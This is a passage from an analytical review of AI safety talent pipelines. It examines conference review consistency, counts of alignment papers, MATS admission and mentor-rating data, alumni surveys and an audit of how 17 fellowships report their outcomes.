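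Older subjects tend to be larger, so age could explain part of this. In their supplement, Chu and Evans compared each subject with itself over time and adjusted for calendar year. With these adjustments, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation by only 0.09, about as much as fifteen years of ageing. Without them, the figure is nearly 0.25, so most of the unadjusted difference between small and large subjects comes from something other than size. Averaging over a category as broad as applied physics might also produce spurious correlations, a concern raised in a Physics Today editorial.

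They also used a measure of "disruption", which is high when later papers cite a new paper without citing the work it built on. The table shows their estimated shares multiplied by the number of papers.

| Papers a year in the subject | Disruptive papers | Number | Highly disruptive papers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 490 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 13,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

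The share of highly disruptive papers is much lower in larger subjects, but their number is still higher. This supports Kidd's argument that a field can gain from growth while its average gets worse. The returns diminish, though, and the last tenfold increase in size less than doubles the number of highly disruptive papers. These figures compare subjects of different sizes, so they aren't forecasts for a subject that grows. The disruption measure also tends to fall when authors write longer reference lists, whether or not research has become less original.

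When a subject grew, the same authors cited its most famous papers more often than before. Its current size affected this 16 to 30 times as much as its size when they entered it, so newcomers are not the main cause of the concentration of attention. Training recruits better would therefore do little to prevent it. Senior researchers would also need help finding good new work, for example from review articles.

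It isn't always harmful for a field's attention to settle on the same papers. Researchers who worry about losing their field's shared understanding might want everyone to know the same fifty. The danger is settling on the wrong fifty, which is quite likely in alignment because the field is young.

### Reviewing under growth

Readers rely on conferences to help sort papers. The main machine learning conferences matter about as much as journals do in other fields, and volunteers review each paper before acceptance. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has twice tested how much its decisions depend on which volunteers review a paper.

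In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) reported in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Each committee accepted about 44 papers, but both accepted only 22 of the same ones, so a second committee would have replaced about half of the programme.

By 2021 submissions had risen from 1,678 to 9,122, and many people thought reviewing had become more random. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with 35% if they had accepted the same share at random. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the review had been repeated.

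The conference grew more than fivefold without its decisions becoming less consistent, which is some of the most direct evidence against the simple view that growth dilutes quality. But the 2014 sample was small, and its true rate of disagreement could have been from about 19 to 33%, so the comparison could have missed a moderate change. Some authors in the second experiment also replied properly only to the committee that seemed more favourable, which may have affected the result.

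Reviewers can also be consistent without being accurate. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers for having long reference lists. If thousands of inexperienced reviewers reward the same superficial features, reviewing can get worse while the rate of disagreement stays the same.

They also checked whether the 2014 scores predicted citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with better scores tended to get more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting the best ones. Range restriction probably explains part of the weak result among accepted papers, since all of them had fairly high scores.

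Greater selectivity would make the decisions more arbitrary. In 2021, the two committees chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for special presentations, and agreed on three. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people who had overseen the disputed papers why the committees had disagreed. In about half of the answers, they described the paper as borderline and said it could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a wrong proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. A fellowship or employer that treats one NeurIPS paper as proof of ability is therefore relying partly on luck, and an applicant with one rejection may be just as good as one with an acceptance.

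The only estimate for recent years is indirect and comes from another large conference, ICLR. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted from 2017 to 2025, when annual submissions rose from 489 to 11,663. Huang separated the quality that each paper's reviewers seemed to agree on from their individual differences, then simulated two committees for each paper. The estimated disagreement between the committees was 20 to 25%, with no reliable upward trend.

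The simulation's estimate is probably a little low. Excluding withdrawn papers, it gave 21.9%, while the 2021 NeurIPS experiment found 26.6%. One reason is that reviewers see one another's opinions before giving a final score, which makes them look more independent and consistent than they were.

By 2025 authors were withdrawing about a quarter of ICLR submissions, so reviewers spent considerable effort on papers that never got a decision. Huang also cites an estimate that language models had substantially modified about 11% of the sentences in ICLR's 2024 reviews. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for the 2026 conferences, so it is still unclear what effect the latest growth in submissions has had, or what effect better models that can write papers and reviews have had.

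### Counting alignment papers

In 2026 a team with a grant from BlueDot counted the safety papers at three large conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. The team used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019. The "AI safety" class covered misalignment and the risks of the most advanced models. Work on fairness, truthfulness, general reliability and making systems more capable went into other classes. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

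| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers grew about fifteenfold, while McAleese's count of technical safety researchers doubled. So most of the new papers must come from people outside the organisations he counted, unless those organisations became far more productive or started sending much more of their work to conferences.

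Affiliations and acknowledgements support this. The team searched them for a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders, and had a language model verify each match. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available. The 2019 figure comes from very few papers, and the search misses perhaps a tenth of affiliations, but neither problem could account for the hundreds of 2026 papers without a link.

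If fellowships trained only a small share of the people now publishing, even perfect admissions would have little effect on the quality of the average safety paper. A funder who wants to raise that average might do more by improving the work of researchers who have already entered the field from elsewhere, as the team behind the count also suggests. Many of these researchers have doctoral training and may be technically stronger than a typical fellow, but they may know less about why alignment researchers consider a problem important.

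Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, is the largest topic, with 657 papers. Training models to behave as intended follows with 457, then resistance to adversarial inputs with 298 and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour with 286. Only 34 papers are about scheming and deception, and nine are about control, ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned. The count leaves out blog posts, company reports, preprints and workshop papers, where much alignment research appears. It is therefore a better guide to what suits a conference than to what the field is doing, and the low number for control doesn't show that few people work on it.

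Misclassification alone can't explain the growth. The model labelled only nine of 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety, so it mislabelled at most 0.3% of that year's ordinary papers. But authors' vocabulary has changed since then. The model uses only titles and abstracts, which are the easiest parts of a paper to relabel, so it may count an ordinary robustness paper as safety because the first sentence now mentions misaligned AI.

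The model classified papers by topic, so the count doesn't measure whether they were correct or useful. Acceptance adds a little information because reviewers catch many poor papers, but if safety papers fare like others, new committees would reject about half of the 999 papers in the 2026 total and accept others instead. To test whether average quality has fallen, someone could draw fifty safety papers from 2022 and fifty from 2026, hide the dates and authors, and ask several experienced researchers to rate them. The raters would recognise some papers and could guess the dates of others from the models they use, but carefully rating these hundred papers would still reveal more about quality than classifying another thousand abstracts.

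## Admission records: can programmes pick good researchers?

Publication statistics leave out the people a programme turned away, so they can't show whether it chose well. Admission records are better for this because they contain what the programme knew about applicants before it chose. The most detailed set comes from the MATS fellowship. MATS (2026) analyses these records in 31 short reports, which compare applications with mentors' decisions, mentor evaluations and alumni publications.

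The analysis is unsigned, but it uses internal data, so its author was almost certainly on the MATS staff. One of the reports, *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, mentions that "Sanyu" re-ran the AI scoring of older applications, and MATS's staff page lists Sanyu Rajakumar as the manager who runs the application process. Another, *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, refers to an instruction file for Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI system probably did many of the calculations. The analysis is best treated as a working document for planning the next round of admissions.

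The text of *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes a growing share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's, but its table shows that share falling from 44% to 35%. Where the text and the tables disagree, the tables are safer to rely on.

### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

Until recently, each MATS stream reviewed its own applicants. For cohort 10, in summer 2026, MATS first reviewed them centrally. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model then removed those who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants.

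In the second stage, a language model graded each application against a rubric. For the empirical track, which three-quarters of applicants chose, research skills made up half of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. The 804 people who remained after this stage applied to particular streams. The streams tested, interviewed or otherwise engaged with 519 of them and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

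The score favours people already close to the field. MATS multiplies the research-skills part by 0.85 if someone's experience is in an adjacent area, and by 0.60 if it is distant, so a biologist with top marks for everything would get 3.2 out of 4. This discount is reasonable because changing fields is difficult, but it lowers the scores of the experienced outsiders who might be ready to mentor others soonest.

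MATS checked the score against mentors' choices. Across the whole empirical track, an applicant whom a mentor ranked had a higher score than an unranked applicant 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This result is partly circular, because applicants who failed the second stage hardly ever got the chance to impress a mentor. Among those who reached the third stage, the figure was 68%, which is probably too low because the applicants with the worst scores had already been eliminated (range restriction).

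*How consistent are streams with the central composite?* reports that the correlation between the central score and a stream's own ranking ranged from −0.60 to +0.88, with a median of 0.20. Most streams ranked only five to ten people, and in lists that short, chance alone would spread the correlations about as widely. The range is therefore not evidence that any particular mentor is looking for something unusual.

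The evidence so far covers only whom mentors wanted. To see who turned out to be good, we have to look at earlier cohorts, whose mentors have rated their fellows.

### What predicted mentors' ratings

From cohort 7 to cohort 9, applicants took the same commercial coding test, made by CodeSignal. The table combines results from *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* and *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*

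| Cohort | How often an accepted applicant had outscored a rejected one on the coding test | Correlation between coding score and mentor's rating | Variation in ratings explained by all application features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71% | −0.11 | 8% |
| 8 | 70% | −0.18 | 34% |
| 9 | 78% | +0.02 | 26% |

The coding test predicted who got in but not who did well. The correlations between test scores and how well fellows did average about −0.09, and the true value could be anywhere from −0.23 to 0.06. Each correlation comes from only 57 to 71 fellows. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

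This conclusion is too confident, because the data can't distinguish a worthless test from a moderately useful one. Only about one applicant in ten met the mentors' standard, and such strict selection can hide a useful test's value, just as height predicts little among NBA players because nearly all of them are tall. One sign of this effect is that in all three cohorts, mentors tended to give better coders lower marks for commitment to the field's mission (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). Good programmers may care less about AI safety, but we would also expect this pattern if weaker programmers were admitted for their commitment.

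The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in fellows' ratings a statistical model could explain from their applications. The written summary gives this as under 25%, although two of the three figures are higher. The figures are also inflated, because a model with several predictors and about 60 fellows will always fit some noise. If the model used five predictors for cohort 7 and nine for the later cohorts, as MATS's description implies, random numbers would explain about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation. The usual correction for this lowers the results to roughly zero, 23% and 12%.

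Human reviewers did better than these figures suggest. In cohorts 8 and 9, MATS's central reviewers scored applicants on research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. Those four scores alone explained 16% and 18% of the variation in ratings, or about 12% in both cohorts after correction. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35 among people who had already passed a demanding selection. In the earlier selection model, a score with a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants had a correlation of only about 0.23 among the top tenth. The comparison is rough because the reviewers' scores didn't decide admission by themselves, but it suggests that reading applications carefully is worth the effort.

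MATS also had a language model count the skills in the same applicants' CVs at three levels of expertise. The counts explained 5 to 6% of the variation, about what noise would produce. MATS says the comparison is unfair to the new system because only the simplest part of the AI grading was re-run on the old applications. Nobody will know whether the full AI score predicts performance until mentors' ratings for cohort 10 are available.

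Even a perfect reading of the application would leave much about a fellow's results unexplained, because they also depend on the project and on how well the fellow and mentor get on.

### What the ratings measure

Mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the programme's mission. The four ratings rise and fall together, although they ought to be fairly separate, since a superb engineer may know little about why people worry about AI. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor explained 60 to 69% of the variation in each cohort, compared with a little more than 25% if the ratings were unrelated.

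MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every specific mark. Some fellows may really be good at everything, but either way the separate ratings add little information. They may not reveal which newcomers have failed to absorb the field's shared understanding, because a mentor impressed by a fellow's experiments may also give a generous mark for knowledge of AI safety.

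Reviewers also grade the fellows' research plans, but their grades agree only weakly with mentors' ratings. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23 in cohort 7, 0.11 in cohort 8 and 0.06 in cohort 9. The grades didn't predict later publications either. The reviewers may be judging something mentors overlook, such as whether the project would reduce any risk, or they may be bad at grading plans.

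### Ratings from cohort 6 to cohort 9

The most direct data on dilution come from *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, which compares mentors' ratings of fellows from mid-2024 to early 2026.

| Cohort | Evaluations | Mean rating out of 10 | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

There is no sign of a decline. If anything, cohort 9 did better, and the rise to 40% is larger than chance would usually produce. But so many fellows score close to 8 that a small change in how mentors score moves many of them across that threshold, and MATS also changed its evaluation forms between cohorts.

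This is a weak test of whether growth lowers quality, because these cohorts barely grew. Cohort 9 had almost the same number of evaluations as cohort 6, and MATS's larger expansion, to 120 fellows, came in cohort 10. The comparison would also miss a modest fall in quality. In the selection model, doubling the intake lowered average performance by 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.2 points on this scale. With 95 evaluations per cohort, two equally good cohorts could easily differ by 0.3 points by chance.

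Ratings could also stay stable while the quality of fellows changed. MATS has brought in many new mentors, who have no earlier fellows to compare with. Mentors who stay may adjust their standards to the people they get, so that a typical fellow is always a 7. Mentors also choose their own fellows and help shape the work, which gives them a reason to think well of both. AI coding tools improved a lot over these two years, so a fellow could get more done without being a better researcher. And if newer mentors mainly want someone who can run experiments, ratings could stay the same while fellows' grasp of the wider problem got worse. Critics and defenders of MATS disagree partly about this last possibility.

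MATS could address the first problem quite easily by comparing the same mentors' ratings across cohorts. This would show whether the arrival of new mentors is hiding a trend, though it wouldn't fix drifting standards.

### Choosing the mentors

MATS also has to choose among mentors. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 researchers applied to mentor and asked for 223 fellows in total, nearly three times the 80 places MATS expected to have. At first sight, this contradicts the claim that the field is short of supervisors.

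It depends on how good the extra mentors would have been. MATS asked 12 advisors from safety organisations, AI companies, policy institutes and funders to rate mentor applicants out of 10. Four of them rated the typical applicant. As a rule, MATS accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more, and took some between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It then decided how many fellows each mentor would get, based partly on the advisors' recommendations and, for returning mentors, on feedback from earlier fellows and research managers.

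MATS calls this a "chain of trust", in which it selects advisors, who select mentors, who select fellows. This is a sensible way for staff to run a programme in subjects they don't know well, but it gives 12 people a lot of influence over what newcomers learn. Interpretability researchers were less likely to be selected than people who worked on evaluations or on overseeing and controlling AI systems. That may have been a good correction, since MATS decided after the previous winter's programme that interpretability was too dominant. But if the advisors share a blind spot, the mentors and fellows will tend to share it. A commenter complained that outsiders couldn't judge the process from statistics about the advisors' backgrounds, and said MATS should publish their names.

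MATS hasn't published a comparison of how fellows fared under highly rated mentors and under those in the 5-to-7 group. Such a comparison would be very useful for deciding how far to expand. If the second group's fellows did just as well, the field would have more supervision capacity than people assume. Mentors who scored below 5 might still be poor teachers, and Waldinger's study of German mathematicians is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

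The number of people who want to mentor has continued to grow. MATS's *Summer 2025* page lists 115 prospective mentors and 57 who took part. The following summer's programme had 100 mentors, so MATS must have either attracted many more good mentor applicants or accepted people it would previously have turned away.

### Early judgements and late bloomers

Many alignment researchers say that early judgements of them were wrong. Lawrence Chan argued this in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023). In 2015 a workshop organiser told Chan that he was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety. OpenAI rejected him for internships in 2017 and 2018 without an interview, and reviewers harshly criticised the first draft of his first paper. By the time he wrote the post, he was testing AI models at the Alignment Research Center and had contributed to at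 least five papers in a year.

Chan argues that applications contain little information and first impressions at conferences even less, and that someone who does badly in one job may do well in a similar one. Several researchers agreed, including one who had been fairly mediocre in three safety internships before finding a subject that suited him. Another commenter pointed out that senior people often think one another's research is useless, so they may mark down a junior researcher for working on an agenda they don't value. He suggested judging skills that are useful on any agenda, though he thought that would be difficult too.

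These stories show that mistakes happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people who were rejected, gave up and would have been poor researchers don't write posts about it. Chan also wrote his post in about four hours, to encourage people who take rejection too hard. The MATS figures are stronger evidence for his view, because they cover everyone in a cohort and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

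*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a similar case from the next cohort. The applicant had no background in machine learning, scored 435 out of 600 on a new coding test, and was rejected by eight of the nine streams he applied to. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, accepted him after an essay and a 25-minute interview. The other eight may have misjudged him, OpenAI may have, or he may just have suited one project. One advantage of letting streams choose is that many independent mentors give unusual people more chances than a single committee would.

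### Doctoral admissions

Universities have far more data on this problem, but their results seem to conflict. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) covers 6,320 applications to a leading American doctoral programme in economics. It builds one score from the GRE, a standardised test, and another from referees' ratings and the wording of their letters. The referees' score had more influence on who got into a top-ten programme. Both scores were related to who became an assistant professor at a top department five or six years later. After adjusting for the rank of the doctoral programme people attended, the paper finds that only the referees' score was still related to getting such a job.

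*Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, by Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, examined programmes that train doctors to do research, using data on 4,659 alumni nationally and more detailed records for 593 graduates of two schools. Grades, entrance-exam scores and the other measures tested didn't predict how people performed on the programme, how much research they did later, or where they worked, even when the top fifth were compared with the bottom fifth.

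Range restriction probably explains much of the disagreement. Bai and colleagues tracked applicants whether or not the programme admitted them, so their data include a wide range of ability. Brass and colleagues studied only people who had got in, and even the bottom fifth of those had impressive records. The studies also measured different things. A top department may hire someone because of a famous referee, which would make the referee's opinion look more accurate than it was. The medical study used broad outcomes such as type of workplace, which may have little to do with scientific excellence.

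In the economics study, referees who wrote for several applicants were more discriminating than those who wrote for only one, and their opinions were more informative. They also tended to be more productive researchers. Fellowships could use this finding directly. It partly answers employers' complaint about academic references, because a professor who has recommended ten people has to put some of them above others, and a programme can compare the letters. Such referees are limited in number, so references add to the demands on senior researchers' time.

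MATS's own evidence on references is less encouraging. In *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of the rest. In cohort 9, fellows with such a referee later got slightly higher ratings, 7.65 compared with 7.31. But *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that knowing where the referee worked added nothing once MATS had the central reviewers' scores. Neither report considered what the referees wrote, which may be more useful.

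### Selection methods that hold up

Programmes can probably identify many of the weakest applicants with little effort. Mentors almost never wanted people with very low central scores, and MATS recommended a firm cut-off that would remove the bottom 30 to 40% of applicants who now reach the third stage. Ranking the rest is much harder. The best-supported method is to have experienced people read about an applicant's past research and judge how independent and productive it was.

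Harder tests don't necessarily identify better researchers. In cohort 10, a joint Anthropic and OpenAI stream set a five-hour engineering task. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found that, among the 87 people who completed the task, their scores on it had a correlation of only 0.05 with the central score and 0.15 with the coding test. We would expect low correlations because all 87 had already passed several stages, and nobody yet knows which of the three scores best predicts research performance. MATS also tried a test of research taste, which agreed with mentors' choices about as well as the central score did.

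A trial period gets closer to the real work. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda uses one in his stream. For summer 2026 he planned to take about 32 people for five weeks of online training, after which some would continue to the full programme, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025). Twenty-three of his trainees also went through MATS's ordinary admissions. Nine passed the central score's threshold, and mentors ranked five of them. Fourteen failed it, and mentors ranked eight. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* warns that Nanda may have ranked some of these people, and the numbers are tiny. Still, data on applicants whom a score would have excluded are rare, and here, once someone had worked with them, those who failed the threshold were ranked about as often as those who passed.

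Trials take a lot of mentors' time, because they have to supervise many people who won't stay. Long applications also take a lot of time, mostly from applicants. The applicant to cohort 11 thought that people like him would need about 18 hours before any interview. If the 804 people who reached the third stage in cohort 10 each spent that long, they spent more than seven years of full-time work in total, about a quarter of the time that 120 fellows spend on a twelve-week programme. A short first application, a careful reading of past work, and paid trials for a few dozen borderline applicants would probably be a better use of everyone's time.

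## Alumni outcomes and the missing comparison groups

Mentors rate fellows only during the fellowship, and a fellow they rate highly may leave the field a year after it ends. To judge whether a programme adds good researchers, we need to know what its fellows went on to do and what they would have done without it. Programmes publish quite a lot about their alumni's jobs and papers, but almost nothing about what difference the programme made.

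### What MATS alumni report

In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023, and reported that 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, 78% in total.

A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni. If none of the 85 or so who didn't reply worked on alignment, the true share was 36%, and if all of them did, it was 90%. The true share was probably somewhat below the 78% found among respondents, because people who have left a field have less reason to fill in its surveys. "Independently" also covers very different situations. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found living on short grants too stressful.

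The survey somewhat eases the fear that trainees would end up making AI more powerful. One respondent reported working on capabilities, and two more did so after the analysis closed. Two of the three were on Anthropic's pretraining team.

About two-thirds of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. MATS asked whether the publication would have happened without the programme, and 78% said it "possibly" or "probably" would not. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and a cautious person could say "possibly" about almost any paper. Some respondents said MATS had brought publication forward by one to six months (14%) or by more than six (10%), and 8% thought it had made the work much better.

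Alumni valued their peers slightly more than their mentors, with 82% calling their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% saying the same of mentorship. The least helpful mentors generally had very little time or little mentoring experience.

A few alumni thought MATS had set them back. One felt they would have become a better engineer by staying in a machine-learning job, and another left feeling out of place in the field and less interested in it.

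### The 2025 survey

MATS ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025 and analysed 106 of the 123 responses. Asked how the programme had helped, people mentioned research or technical skill (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional contacts (24), a mentor's reference (21) and individual support from staff (13). MATS wrote in its summary that contacts and credentials dominate. Because skill was the most common single answer, that claim is defensible only if one groups résumés and references together as credentials.

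A fellowship adds to what a growing field can do if it teaches fellows to do better research. If it only improves their résumés, its main effect may be to put them ahead of other candidates for the same jobs, and the credential will count for less as more people have it.

The survey's figures on employers look wrong. Across all cohorts, about 95% of respondents are listed at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a leading AI company, so at least three-quarters would have to be at both. Safety teams inside AI companies could explain some of that overlap, but hardly all of it. The table also lists all four respondents from the 2024 extension at leading AI companies. MATS followed up with 18 of the 36 people on that extension in late 2024. Most had wanted to join such a company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. People may have changed jobs in the following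 months, but an error in processing the answers seems more likely.

That smaller follow-up is probably a better guide to what happens soon after a fellowship. About five months after the extension, 61% of the 18 people were working full-time on AI safety and 22% were doing some safety-related work. Three had no paid position, which MATS considered a partial failure of its support for people leaving the programme.

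The 2025 publication figures are more believable because MATS also tracks the papers of fellows who don't answer surveys. Among survey respondents from cohorts 6 and 7, 74% had published since the programme. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports 76% for all tracked fellows from those cohorts. The tracking data is more recent, so fellows had more time to publish, but the respondents don't seem to have been unusually successful on this measure.

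The tracker also separates people who did only the main phase from those who went on to the extension.

| Cohort | Published, main phase only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

In every cohort, people who stayed longer were more likely to publish. The extra months probably helped, since many fellows say they have only begun to make progress when the main phase ends. But in 2024 applicants for the extension needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding, so those accepted were likely to publish anyway. Fellows in cohort 8 have had less time to publish, so their lower rates don't show a decline.

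Programmes tend to leave out qualifications when they advertise their figures. In a recruitment post for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security. In another announcement of the same programme, it specified that this figure covered only people who had graduated before 2025. The current figure, 75% of people who graduated before 2026, isn't directly comparable because it includes more recent graduates, who have had less time to find a job.

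### Results from other fellowships

Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of fellows in past cohorts have joined the company to work full-time on safety. In an earlier recruitment notice, with a deadline in January 2026, Anthropic said over 80% had produced papers. The programme began with a pilot planned for 10 to 15 fellows.

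The fall from 80% to 65% during rapid growth fits what a critic of expansion would predict, but it could have other explanations. The larger total may include fellows who have only just finished or are still working, and a fellow can produce a paper without publishing it. Anthropic could resolve this by reporting the share of each cohort that had published within a year of finishing.

The hiring figure is better evidence of quality than most placement rates, because Anthropic had watched these fellows work for months before hiring them. It doesn't show how much the fellowship added to the field, since a fast-growing company would have filled most of those jobs anyway.

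In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay estimated that about 80% of the alumni whose profiles he collected were still working in AI safety, but warned that the figure was rough. He had used AI tools to extract some of the data and had no formal definition of safety work. He could also find only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimated was a third to a half of the total, and someone who has moved to an unrelated job may well leave it off. He added in a discussion of the data that about 4.5% were working at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

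Adding up different programmes' successes would count many people more than once. In Clay's data, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. One alignment researcher described starting at AI Safety Camp, taking an introductory course, doing two rounds of MATS and then living on research grants for over a year.

Another approach is to ask people already in the field how they got there. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes a 2023 survey in which 329 people named their main influences. A quarter listed a university group among their top four, and a fifth listed 80,000 Hours. There is little evidence on university groups, and this survey suggests that they matter. But it mostly covers influences from 2020 to 2022, and it leaves out everyone who attended a group and then did something else.

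### Two questions behind every placement

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, argued in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that a placement adds a researcher to the field only if the person would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have filled the job with someone equally good.

Suppose 80 of a fellowship's 100 alumni work in AI safety. If 50 of them would have done so without the fellowship, it brought 30 people into the field. If employers would have found equally good people for 20 of those 30 jobs, the fellowship added only 10 researchers, unless the people who would have been hired instead found other safety work. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with an 80% placement rate.

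Thomas-Walters thinks the most significant figure in MATS's 2024 report may be that 30% of alumni said they would have attended without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. This is plausible, but a motivated person might still not have found someone to teach them alignment research. The alumni also answered after they knew how the programme had gone, and some may have meant that they valued the mentorship more than the money.

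New organisations provide the best evidence on whether alumni took jobs that other candidates would have filled, because the jobs at these organisations didn't exist before. The founder of Apollo Research told MATS that his organisation would not exist without the programme. The founders of Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, thought MATS had probably brought their research agenda forward by more than a year. However, if these organisations had not been founded, the same funders might have supported a different team.

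For ordinary jobs, only employers know who else they could have hired. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation that came close to addressing this question, 80,000 Hours, which identified 15 headhunting placements where the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate. In the discussion of her article, she suggested asking managers after each hire who else was in the final group and what they would have done without this candidate. That would take each manager a few minutes. Programmes may also save employers time by screening applicants, even when they add nobody to the field, and the same managers could estimate how much time.

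### The audit of 17 programmes

Thomas-Walters searched for what 17 programmes had published about their own results, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR, PIBBSS, BlueDot and the Anthropic fellowship. She used AI for the first search and then checked every figure against the programme's website.

| Practice | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants | 0 |
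| Chose outcome measures before a cohort began | 0 |
| Published the full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Published the response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Published caveats next to the main figure | 2 |

Some of the most impressive claims had the least support. BlueDot stated that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define the term or say how many graduates it had counted. LASR Labs, a London research programme, stated only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. MATS and ARENA published proper reports, in which they gave more modest figures and described some of the figures' limitations.

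She also noticed that the best-funded programmes tended to share the fewest details. Kidd replied that MATS has the most money of these programmes and publishes a lot. He added that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed internal studies of MATS but never released them. The audit therefore shows that outsiders can't check whether the programmes work, even if others have studied them privately.

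The audit soon prompted ML4Good, which runs eight-day residential bootcamps and was not among the 17, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate, an attempt to allow for people who didn't respond, caveats and the full cost per outcome. ML4Good chose its measures before surveying alumni, though not before the bootcamps. It still has no comparison group, but intends to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

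### AI Safety Camp's outside assessment

AI Safety Camp forms small teams that work part-time and online under a research lead. It runs on little money, and it was the only programme in the audit that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd suggested that the camp did this because it was struggling to raise funds.

Holton and Yagudin (2024) carried out the assessment for the consultancy Arb Research, which received $10,000 for it. Both of Arb's directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp. Holton investigated independently, though the directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication.

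Only 24 people, about a tenth of all participants, answered the survey, so Arb also looked up the careers of 101 people from three earlier camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp and had since published something other than their camp project. Holton then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

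Eight out of 101 is 7.9%, which is within Holton's best guess of 5 to 10%. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 15% from chance alone. In the survey, four of the 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If it changed nobody else's career, that would be 1.6% of all 249 participants.

Arb estimated a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. The most and least favourable assumptions gave a range of $6,000 to $60,000, still less than the $80,000 a year that Arb thought it cost to fund an independent researcher. Arb did not assess how good the new researchers were, because it found the quality of safety research too difficult to judge.

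Arb also had no comparison group. It acknowledged that the camp attracts people who are already interested, so even the eight may not have needed the camp. Still, Holton had expected almost everyone to be on the way into the field already, and was surprised to find several whose careers had clearly changed direction.

Kidd replied that MATS mostly speeds up people who might have entered the field anyway. He thought its participants should therefore be compared with junior researchers who get a small grant, move to a city with other researchers and hope that a mentor answers their emails.

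### A study of near-miss applicants

Programmes already have much of what they need for a better comparison. Thomas-Walters proposes regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below an admission threshold.

1. Decide in advance what counts as success. She suggests full-time work on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision, with publication as a secondary measure.
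2. Deal with privacy. Applicants gave their details for a different purpose, so a programme needs fresh consent or a documented legal justification, and should remove names before the analysis.
3. Take the application scores from old cohorts and pick out people on either side of the threshold.
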